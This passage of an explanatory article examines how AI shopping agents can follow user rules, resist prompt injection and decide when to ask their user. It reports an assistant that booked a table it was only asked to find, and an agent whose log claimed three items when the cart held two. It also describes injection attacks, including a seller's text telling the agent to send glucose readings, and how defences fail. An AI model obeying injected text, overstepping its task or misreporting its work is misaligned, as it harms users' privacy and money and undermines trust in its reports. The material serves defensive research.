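| Income tax | 7% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Basketball transfers | 25% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

The logic program helped a great deal with baggage fees and made the answers more consistent. When the researchers reworded the baggage questions, for example by adding distractions or a frustrated tone, GPT-OSS's score fell from 38% to 27% with the prompt alone, but only from 100% to 98% with the logic program. With the logic program, the model also used about a tenth as many tokens (the pieces of text it processes) per baggage question, because it no longer had to read the whole policy each time.

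The comparison probably overstates how much the best current agents would benefit. All four models are open-weight and well behind the leading models, and their prompt-only answers averaged at most 63 tokens, which leaves little room to work out a fee step by step.

Workplace conduct is the closest of the four to a rule with the word "reasonable", because its rules are simple but require judgement. The logic program made no consistent difference there. In one case, Granite read a reminder that vaping before meetings breaks company policy and recorded it as a case of substance abuse. The solver then applied the rule correctly to this false fact. Small factual errors had similar effects elsewhere. For example, Granite recorded a passenger from Wuhan as flying within the United States, which changed the fee from $2,314 to $2,249.

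The income tax results are the most informative about translation. All four models scored 31% overall, and 58%, 28% and 7% at the three levels of difficulty. The models differ greatly in size, but they all used the same logic program, so most of the errors probably came from the program. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of the generated programs have gaps. They didn't score the translations separately, so there is no direct figure for how often a translated rule is correct.

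Sam's three sentences are far simpler than a tax code, and a current model would probably translate them without an obvious mistake, but it would still have to resolve ambiguities he never noticed. The baggage policy, for example, didn't specify which of a passenger's bags was free, so the solver found two or three valid answers to 94 of the 300 questions. The researchers set it to choose the cheapest answer, though an airline might have chosen differently.

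### Following a rule that Sam didn't mean

Suppose the agent places two 45-euro orders on the same evening. Each payment matches P₁, so an engine can prove that the agent followed the policy, yet Sam has spent 90 euros. He may have meant a limit of 60 euros per order, per dinner or per day. His sentence is ambiguous, and whoever translated it chose "per order", perhaps without noticing the ambiguity.

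Confirmations can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose Sam also lets the agent make larger payments, with a duty that he confirm first. Under the definitions of both Bonatti and colleagues and Salas and colleagues, fulfilling a duty once can permit any number of later actions. If Sam confirms a 70-euro order in January, the agent could make a 500-euro payment in March without asking. To prevent this, the rule has to link each payment to its own confirmation.

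F₁ also has a gap, because it protects glucose readings but not the statement "this customer is pre-diabetic". If Sam lets the agent share health data that helps with substitutions, the agent could send that statement to the supermarket without breaking any rule. Sam would still feel betrayed, because he cared about keeping his condition private rather than the readings themselves.

A proof can't catch these errors because they arise earlier, when somebody turns Sam's intention into a rule. Sam therefore has to be involved in that step, preferably without reading any logic.

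One way to involve Sam is to have a model explain the formal rule to him in ordinary language. The model should see only the formal rule, because it may repeat his original sentence if it sees that too. Concrete cases are probably more effective, because Sam can easily answer a question like "May I place two 45-euro orders tonight?" If his answer leads to a new version of the rule, the comparison method by Salas and colleagues can check whether the new version permits anything that the old one did not.

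## Can rule checks hold when a website tries to mislead the agent?

Rules are harder for a policy engine to enforce when a website deliberately misleads the agent. Suppose an outside seller lists a curry paste on the supermarket's site, and the description includes an instruction to enter the customer's recent glucose readings with the order. Sam would probably ignore it, but a language model may treat it as part of its task. This is an example of prompt injection, which is text in a page or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction.

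*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) groups prompt injection with older security flaws in which commands and data travel through the same channel. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a web form and a carelessly written site runs it. Programmers solved this by setting the structure of the database query before adding the user's input, so the database can't treat the input as a command. Language models have no such fix, because Sam's request and the seller's description reach the model as one stream of text, so software outside the model has to keep them apart.

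Browser agents are especially exposed to misleading instructions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that any page, embedded document, advert or script can carry one, and that an agent that obeys it can do a lot of damage by filling in forms, clicking buttons or downloading files. A single supermarket page may contain text from the supermarket, its sellers, its customers and its advertisers.

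### How well do models resist on their own?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 leading models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, but the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

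Newer models do much better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists resistance to prompt injection as the largest gain in its agent safety tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that, according to the card, no attacks on browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts still succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model.

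The risk to any one of Sam's orders may now be small. But if one scenario in a hundred were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include no vulnerable scenarios about 27% of the time, and real attackers can look for weaknesses the test didn't cover. Sam would be safer with a defence that works even when the model is fooled.

### Separating instructions from page content

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, one that plans and acts but never reads untrusted text, and one that reads it but can't act. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this idea. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For Sam's order, the steps would be:

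1. A privileged model reads Sam's request and a description of the available tools, but no web pages. It writes a short program that finds a paste, extracts its price and ingredients, checks the total and pays.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the seller's text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return values, such as a price.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Values computed from it inherit these tags.
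4. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the action.

The seller's instruction reaches only the quarantined model. It may cause that model to return a wrong price, but it can't give the program a new step that discloses glucose readings. Researchers call this protection control-flow integrity. The tags deal with another danger, that a page will change the data used in an existing step, such as the account that receives a payment.

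Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the separation without any policies. They adapted AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection, so that a coordinating agent divided each task among several others. For each model, the table gives the share of 949 attacked tasks in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
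| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL greatly helped the two older models that were easiest to mislead. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

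All the attacks that got past CaMeL exploited the boundary between two agents. One agent correctly treated a web page's text as data, then included it in a message to another agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the tags on the data. Sam's and Jane's agents would need something similar, because a recipe that Sam's agent forwards could contain an instruction for Jane's. But Peters-Gill and colleagues studied only hierarchies, where one agent gives orders to another, and Sam's agent isn't in charge of Jane's.

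### The cost in completed tasks

On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most of the losses occurred because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. For example, if the program doesn't account for green peppers being out of stock, it has no step for choosing yellow ones.

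Policy checks can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 67% of the attempts without policy checks and 37.5% with them. With MiMo-v2.5, the rate fell from 71% to 37.5%. The checks blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but only a handful had succeeded without them.

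*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. An adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. Both comparisons come from developers of competing designs, who may not have achieved CaMeL's best performance.

The policies can block useful tasks, because these often depend on untrusted data. A rule that no web page may influence a payment would block all of Sam's orders, since the price comes from the shop's page. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose program can "endorse" particular values, which means accepting them despite their source. The agent has to choose which values to endorse before it reads anything from outside. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the attempts, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

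Garby and colleagues also proved that their system tracks labels correctly, and used a computer to check the proofs. They had found that CaMeL can lose track of private data when the program skips a step. Suppose a program changes a variable only if Sam's glucose is normal. An unchanged variable then reveals that his glucose is high, but CaMeL may still treat the variable as public because the step that would have labelled it never ran.

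A program written in advance has other advantages. Nikolaou and colleagues check the entire program before it runs, using rules about the order of events. Two rules for Sam might be:

AG(pay ⇒ total_checked)

AG(order ⇒ AF receipt_sent)

AG means "at every point in every possible run", and AF means "eventually, whatever happens". Under these rules, the agent may pay only after checking the total, and every order must eventually lead to a receipt. CaMeLoT turns the program into a diagram of its possible states, and software called a model checker searches the diagram for a run that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of that run and can repair the program before the agent pays. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that the check may reject some safe programs because the diagram simplifies loops.

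Programs can also make agents more consistent when nobody is attacking them. In *Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote its behaviour as a program that it could reuse on similar tasks. In simulated customer service for a telecom company, it followed the company's rules and solved the task on all four attempts in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.4% for an ordinary agent using the same model. For an airline, the figures were 60% and 58%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. None of the paper's six benchmarks involves an attacker, so these results are evidence of reliability rather than security.

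### What changes in a browser?

CaMeL works best with tools whose effects are known, such as one that sends money, but in a browser, a click might open a recipe or place an order. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots. The planning model never sees the screen, so it has to prepare for every situation in advance. Its programs contained an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo's tasks.

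Of 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the protected agent completed only 28% on its first attempt and 57% at least once in five attempts. The first-attempt figure is more relevant to Sam, because he can't have his agent place five orders and keep the best one.

An alternative is to let the agent read pages but restrict where data can go. Browsers already do this for scripts through the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin (the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address) from reading data from another. An agent can bypass this policy by accident, because it keeps what it read on the pharmacy's site when it moves on to the supermarket's.

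Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, using imitation websites and invented personal data. ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI has since retired, followed injected instructions and leaked the targeted data to another site in 99 of 150 runs. Pharmacy data was the target in 15 of the 150 runs, and Atlas leaked it in nine of those.

SOPGuard labels data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different site. In its developers' tests, it prevented all leaks between sites and made the agent only 2% to 6% slower. However, it can't stop an instruction on the supermarket's page from triggering an unwanted purchase there. It would also ask Sam before the agent copied his address from another site, even though copying it is a normal part of ordering food.

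### Checking each action

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) labels individual parts of a page instead of whole sites. The user lists the sites whose operators he trusts, and these operators mark which text they vouch for and who may read any private data. The supermarket would vouch for its own prices, but not for customers' reviews or the seller's description. Everything on other sites counts as untrusted.

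SPIDES replaces untrusted and private text with placeholders before the model sees the page. The model can ask a quarantined model to process the hidden text, or reveal it and accept tighter limits on what it does next. Ordinary software then checks each action against two conditions:

- **Trusted action:** no untrusted text has influenced the action, either through what the model has read or through the values it is using.
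- **Permitted flow:** the receiving site may read all the private data that the action could disclose.

In symbols, the second condition is *site* ∈ *R*(context) ∩ *R*(data), where *R*(*x*) is the set of readers permitted to see *x*. The context is everything the model has seen so far, and the data is any hidden values in the action.

Opening a page, clicking or submitting a form on a trusted site must meet the first condition, because the user may be signed in there. On untrusted sites, these actions can meet either condition. Filling in a form without submitting it can also meet either condition, whether or not the site is trusted. If an action fails the check, SPIDES asks the user.

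Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 imitation websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. In 50 of the attacks, they tested the worst case by letting the attacker choose the model's next actions as soon as the model had read the attacker's text. The attack results therefore measure the defence rather than the model's own resistance. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed.

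| Model | No defence | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did better with the defence partly because hiding passwords and phishing messages stopped its provider's safety filters from blocking some tasks.

These losses are much smaller than CaMeL's, but SPIDES relies more on its user. It needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and the experiment assumed a user who always recognizes an unsafe request. It also roughly doubled the cost of running the models, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task. The biggest practical obstacle is probably that websites would have to add the labels and keep them accurate.

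### The grocer's page

Suppose Sam trusts the supermarket's site. His glucose readings carry a label that lets only him read them, while the label on Jane's allergy lets the supermarket read it too. The seller's description of the curry paste still contains the instruction.

1. The agent opens the product page. The supermarket has marked the description as untrusted, so the model sees only a placeholder.
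2. The model reveals the description because it needs the ingredients. From now on, SPIDES treats everything the model proposes as possibly influenced by the seller.
3. The model is fooled and tries to type the glucose readings into the order form. The first condition fails because of the description, and the second because the supermarket may not read the data. SPIDES stops and asks Sam.
4. The agent types in the allergy. The supermarket may read this, so the second condition holds and the check allows it.
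5. The agent tries to place the order. Submitting a form on a trusted site requires the first condition, which still fails, so SPIDES asks Sam even if the basket costs only 45 euros.

The last request may annoy Sam, since he allowed payments of up to 60 euros. But the check can't distinguish a description that only supplied the ingredients from one that misled the model into buying the wrong paste.

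The labels also help with a gap in Sam's rule about glucose readings, which didn't cover the statement "this customer is pre-diabetic". If the model infers this from the readings, the statement inherits their label. But if Sam mentions his condition in his request, the labels don't protect it, at least in the tested setup, which labelled the user's request as public.

The result is different if the supermarket's own checkout page has a field for the readings. Sam trusts the supermarket, so the page's text counts as trusted and the first condition holds. SPIDES would then let the agent fill in the field and submit the form, even though the supermarket isn't a permitted reader. Zverev and colleagues allow this because no attacker has influenced the decision, but their definition of an attacker doesn't include a trusted shop that asks for too much.

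Sam's prohibition, F₁, would stop the disclosure, because it applies to every shop no matter who suggested sending the data. His agent should therefore check both the labels and his own rules. The labels would also help the policy engine recognize glucose readings that appear under another name.

### What can still go wrong?

If the labels are right and every action goes through the check, untrusted text can't make the agent place an order or send private data to an unauthorized site without Sam's approval, no matter how badly it fools the model. The guarantee limits what data can influence and where it can go, but it doesn't ensure that the data is true.

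If the supermarket's own page wrongly lists the paste as free of shellfish, the agent will still buy it. Similarly, in the two attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent, the user had asked it to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill with a false one. A check on the data's source could have stopped these payments only by blocking every payment based on a bill in a file, including honest ones. For an allergy, the agent could compare the shop's ingredients with the manufacturer's list, which would catch an error that appears in only one of them.

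An attacker can also use steps that the rules already permit, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". Many of their agent's programs already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so an advert that looked like one could get the agent to click through to another site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second model as a check, but some attacks got past both. A misleading description could similarly steer Sam's agent towards an expensive paste, and CaMeL's separation wouldn't prevent it.

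Finally, a policy may be too loose. If Sam adds a dishonest shop to his trusted list, the shop can mark any text it likes as trusted. SPIDES also identifies readers by site, so it can't always distinguish between recipients on the same site, which Zverev and colleagues acknowledge could allow some leaks. For example, permission to tell the supermarket about Jane's allergy might also let the agent mention it in a public product review there. To prevent this, Sam would need a separate rule against public posts, and the supermarket's labels would have to show which forms publish what the agent types.

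## When should an agent ask its user?

Several of the checks described so far end with a question to Sam. Asking about every step would save him little work on the shopping, but an agent that never asked would sometimes make choices he would have refused. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, reports that the investor Jason Yeh asked an AI assistant to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee.

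### A simple rule

The agent should ask when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the cost of interrupting its user:

*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the agent's choice is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. Suppose the supermarket has no coconut milk and the agent wants to substitute coconut cream. A bad substitution would ruin the curry and waste 40 euros' worth of food, and interrupting Sam costs the equivalent of 0.50 euros. If *p* is 2%, the expected loss is 0.80 euros, so the agent should ask. If *p* is 1%, the expected loss is 0.40 euros, so it should go ahead. The break-even point is 1.25%.

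*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to software that could either act for its user or leave the user in control. Newer methods estimate the value of information, meaning how much an answer is likely to improve the result. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, because they ignore the stakes. Such an agent would ask about a brand of salt as readily as about a curry paste. In tests that included flight booking and online shopping, weighing the value of an answer against the user's effort worked at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

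An answer can also remove a lot of uncertainty without being useful. If the agent doesn't know which of two equally priced brands of rice Sam prefers, asking would settle it, but he may hardly care. The system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore chooses questions by how much they improve the outcome, and it completed tasks more successfully with fewer questions.

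In a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate where to place checks by comparing the time a user spends confirming each stage with the time needed to find an error, correct it and have the agent redo the work. In a study with 48 participants, placing checks this way cut task time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. But the model counts only time, and it assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step, such as adding the wrong peppers to a basket. It therefore doesn't fit steps that can't be undone, such as disclosing the user's information.

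### Where the rule breaks down

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. An agent is well calibrated if about 1% of the choices it considers 1% likely to be wrong are wrong. If 5% of them are wrong, the expected loss on the coconut cream is 2 euros, four times the cost of asking, but the agent won't ask because it still estimates 1%. The most dangerous mistakes are those the agent considers almost impossible. For example, if it misses the word "kapi" on a label, it may put the chance that the paste contains shrimp near zero.

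An allergic reaction is also hard to value in euros. If the agent valued a severe reaction at 100,000 euros and put its probability at one in a million, the expected loss would be 0.10 euros, and it would buy the paste without asking. If it used a million euros, it would ask. Jane's safety shouldn't depend on an arbitrary number, especially as she bears the risk while Sam is the one interrupted. Asking Sam may not help either, because he may not know what kapi is. The agent should check the ingredients every time, and choose another paste if it can't.

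Other irreversible actions, such as disclosing private data, also need separate treatment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for them.

### Asking only when something is missing

Wright proposes that an agent ask its user only when it lacks the context or confidence to continue. From the answers, the agent learns which sources the user believes, what data they are willing to share and how they like to make decisions. In Wright's example, Nigel asks his agent to arrange a dinner with Jun. The agent asks him for any permission it lacks, as in the calendar demonstration. If it can't tell whether to believe Jun's agent, it also asks whether he trusts what Jun says about her own calendar for booking an event.

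Wright also suggests saving up questions for a convenient moment, such as when Nigel is at the gym. This makes each interruption less disruptive, but some questions can't wait. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that, in theory, the value of a clarifying question depends on when the agent asks it. For example, asking whether Jane likes coriander is nearly useless once the agent has bought the ingredients.

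Software can easily detect when an agent lacks permission, but it is harder to detect when the agent lacks confidence, because the agent has to estimate when it is likely to be wrong, which is the calibration problem again.

### Learning from earlier decisions

Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, try to avoid this problem for decisions about sharing data. Their system, ARIEL, acts alone only if a new decision follows from earlier ones. It describes each request by the type of data, the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, and the purpose or conditions. It then works as follows:

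1. A language model reads the user's earlier decisions and writes a ranked list, a very simple ontology, for each of these parts except the person. One such list puts public information at level 1, contact details at level 4 and health data at level 6. For recipients, a higher level means less trust. Where the earlier decisions don't settle the order, the model relies on general social norms.
2. When a new request arrives, ARIEL looks for earlier ones that differ from it in at most one part. The model places the two differing values on the relevant list.
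3. Fixed rules compare the levels. An earlier approval extends to a new request at the same level or a lower one. An earlier refusal extends to a new request at the same level or a higher one.
4. If several earlier decisions apply, the majority wins. If none apply, or there is a tie, ARIEL asks the user.

For example, if a user had approved giving a bank their full social security number to open an account, ARIEL would let the same bank have part of the number for the same purpose without asking. If the user had approved only part of the number, ARIEL would ask before sharing all of it.

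The method could go wrong with Sam's data. An allergy and a glucose reading are both health data, so both would probably be at level 6. If Sam had let the supermarket learn about an allergy, ARIEL might infer that it could also send his glucose readings for the same purpose. His explicit prohibition should therefore override anything software infers from his past choices.

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two existing surveys about sharing data, using answers from 500 people in one on smart home assistants and 302 in one on education. For each person, the system was given 60 decisions and had to predict ten others. The table shows GPT-5's F1 score for approvals, which is high only if the system approves most of what the person approved and little that the person refused. The scores leave out requests that the system referred to the user.

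| Method | Smart home: score | Smart home: requests decided | Education: score | Education: requests decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, must decide | 79.0% | 100% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Model alone, may defer | 80.0% | 98% | 74.4% | 98% |
| ARIEL | 87.4% | 76% | 84.8% | 53% |

On the education data, ARIEL reduced the shortfall from a perfect score by 40.6% compared with a model that was allowed to defer, but it left nearly half the requests to the user. The model alone scored 82.0% on the requests that ARIEL decided and 65.3% on the rest. Most of ARIEL's advantage here therefore comes from selecting which requests to refer to the user, not from making better decisions. That is still useful because the model alone rarely deferred, even when it had little information.

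Sam could also trace each of ARIEL's decisions to the earlier choices behind it. But he would have to check the rankings. Flemings and colleagues examined 20 errors and found that ten came from a faulty ranking, often because a recipient such as "housemates" had appeared only once or twice before. Another five arose because people contradicted their own earlier decisions. The surveys weren't about agents, and the tests assumed that nobody was trying to manipulate the system.

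### Do people notice mistakes when asked?

The simple rule assumes that Sam will catch the mistake if the agent asks him. If he catches only a share *q* of mistakes, asking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* × *q* > *c*. In the coconut cream example with a 2% risk, *q* would have to be above 62.5%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a far lower figure for people supervising a coding agent. The study showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command per session in a permission prompt, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make such checks the default in most of its Claude apps.

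Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Willison (2026) agrees that the fatigue is real but notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Even so, the result counts against defences like SPIDES, which were tested on the assumption that the user always recognizes an unsafe request.

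People without a software background did better in a different setting, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. When an automated reviewer referred doubtful actions to participants, 53.9% of the seven were blocked.

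A third group wrote their own rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. They still reported feeling in control. For private data, "never" would have blocked every excessive action without stopping a useful one, but only 10 of the 35 people in this group chose it. So Sam is probably right to prohibit his agent from sharing his glucose readings, rather than have it ask each time.

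Users seem to approve fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gives them more information. Suppose Sam's agent copies the glucose readings into a file called "shopping notes" and later asks whether it may send the file to the supermarket. The request looks harmless unless Sam knows what the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts for such cases with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. When they also saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log, they approved 32.5%. When the prompt combined the same facts to state the action's consequence, they approved 24.2%, although the difference between these last two results may be due to chance. Volunteers took about 33 seconds per decision with the consequence prompt,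 twice as long as with the ordinary one.

Sam could instead approve a whole plan at once. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they give plans more attention. But a flawed plan can look convincing. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks, three of which came with flawed plans. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct result. Those who could edit the plans improved one of the flawed ones but made the good ones slightly worse. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so current agents would make fewer of these mistakes, though the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

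Overtrust means relying on an agent more than its performance justifies, and a good explanation can make it worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In one case, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that 36 people doing programming tasks were also often highly confident while missing hidden defects.

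These studies used different tasks, and several were small, so none of them provides a reliable value of *q* for grocery shopping. They suggest that *q* is often well below 1 and falls as questions accumulate. An unnecessary question therefore takes a few seconds to answer and can also lower *q* for later questions. If the agent asks about coconut cream every week, Sam may stop reading its questions before it asks about something important.

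### Does a habitual click count as consent?

Suppose Sam approves 50 harmless requests and then, without reading it, approves a request to send his glucose readings to the supermarket. He has technically given the agent permission, but consent normally requires understanding what one is agreeing to and having a real opportunity to refuse.

The supermarket has reasons to hold Sam to his click. He could have read the prompt, the supermarket can't tell how carefully he did, and no shop could rely on an order if careless approvals never counted. The agent's provider has less reason to hold him to it, because it decides how often the agent asks and what the prompt says, and it can see from its records that users approve almost everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of the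 reports, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompts didn't explain what the action would do. A provider that sends Sam many vague prompts shouldn't treat his click as agreement to an unusual disclosure.

An approval given out of habit can still be meaningful. If Sam approves the same 45-euro order every Friday without reading it, he would almost certainly have approved it after reading it too. So a reasonable test is whether he would have given the same answer if he had read and understood the request.

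It is sometimes hard to tell from the outside whether a user has thought about an approval. Participants in Yan's study approved 24 of 56 excessive actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, while others may have clicked without thinking. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. A system like ARIEL could then treat a careless approval as a reason to share similar data again.

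When a request contradicts one of Sam's rules, the agent should therefore make him change the rule before it acts on the request, rather than offer the usual "approve" button. This would be a nuisance, but it should happen rarely, and he would be much more likely to notice what he was giving up. Whether his click shifts legal responsibility to him is a separate question. His click can't stand in for Jane's consent, because she never saw the prompt.

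## How can a website tell whom an agent acts for?

Suppose Sam reads an order, understands it and approves it. The supermarket sees none of this. It only receives a request for 45 euros' worth of groceries, which raises three questions:

- Which software is sending the request?
- Which person does the software act for?
- What has that person authorized?

The supermarket might recognize ChatGPT without knowing which user sent it. Or it might know that the agent is Sam's without knowing whether he lets it change his stored card. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "authenticated delegation" for arrangements that let a website verify which agent it is dealing with, whom the agent acts for, and what that person allows it to do.

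### What does a password prove?

If an agent signs in with Sam's password, the supermarket gets poor answers to all three questions. It can't tell whether the agent, Sam or a thief has signed in, and it has to let any of them do everything Sam is allowed to do.

Websites can try to work out for themselves what software is visiting. A browser normally sends its name in a line of text called the User-Agent, but any program can copy that line. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found less obvious differences between six web agents in their headers, the lines of technical information sent with each request. One of the six, Browser Use, broke a rule about these headers in 89% of its requests. A website can only guess from such clues, and an agent's developer can remove them. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is partly about whether an agent has to identify itself.

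Too much access can do harm even if nobody is dishonest. South and colleagues imagine an agent that signs in to a medical portal as a doctor. The portal gives it every record, including a video that the agent can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. With information about the agent's limits, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video.

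A company that doesn't want to give agents this much access can block them. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* calls the choice "all or nothing".

### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for identifying the software. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops standards for the Internet, is working on it, and Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the September draft. It relies on digital signatures. An agent's provider keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anybody can check one with the public key. When Sam's agent visits the supermarket:

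1. The agent signs its request and adds the web address where its provider publishes its public keys.
2. The supermarket fetches the keys from that address, unless it already has a recent copy.
3. It checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the supermarket can apply its rules for that address, for example by admitting the agent or limiting how many requests it may send.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with a key from that address signed the request. The provider could still be dishonest, and Sam may not have authorized the order. The draft doesn't cover user authentication or delegation. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that a signature doesn't show that a language model is involved, because an ordinary script can use the same identity.

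If a signature covers only the supermarket's domain name, anyone who intercepts it can attach it to any request to that site until it expires. A provider whose key leaks can remove the key from its published list, but a website may still accept it until the site next refreshes its copy of the list. The draft defines no way to revoke a key sooner, so short-lived signatures are the main protection.

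Companies are already using Web Bot Auth, though the IETF has not finished it. According to *web-bot-auth*, the working group was due to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, but the text was still a working draft in September. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, already checks Web Bot Auth signatures in its security products. Most requests on the Web carry no signature, and Meunier and Major point out that a website can learn nothing about the sender from a missing one.

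### A token for Sam's order

To identify the person and the limits of the agent's authority, South and colleagues propose extending two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to an account at another, for example so that a calendar can read bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds sign-in through an identity provider such as Google, which vouches for the user. In the proposal, Sam signs in to his identity provider and registers his agent there. The agent then carries three tokens, which are small pieces of signed data:

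- The **user's ID token** contains the identity provider's information about Sam, as in an ordinary sign-in.
- The **agent's ID token** identifies the agent and can describe what it is able to do.
- The **delegation token** is Sam's signed statement that this agent may act for him. It refers to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent.

The next table shows what the delegation token could contain for Sam's groceries. South and colleagues don't specify how to word the limits, so these entries are examples.

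| Part | Content | What the supermarket checks |
|---|---|---|
| User | Reference to Sam's ID token | The identity provider vouches for Sam |
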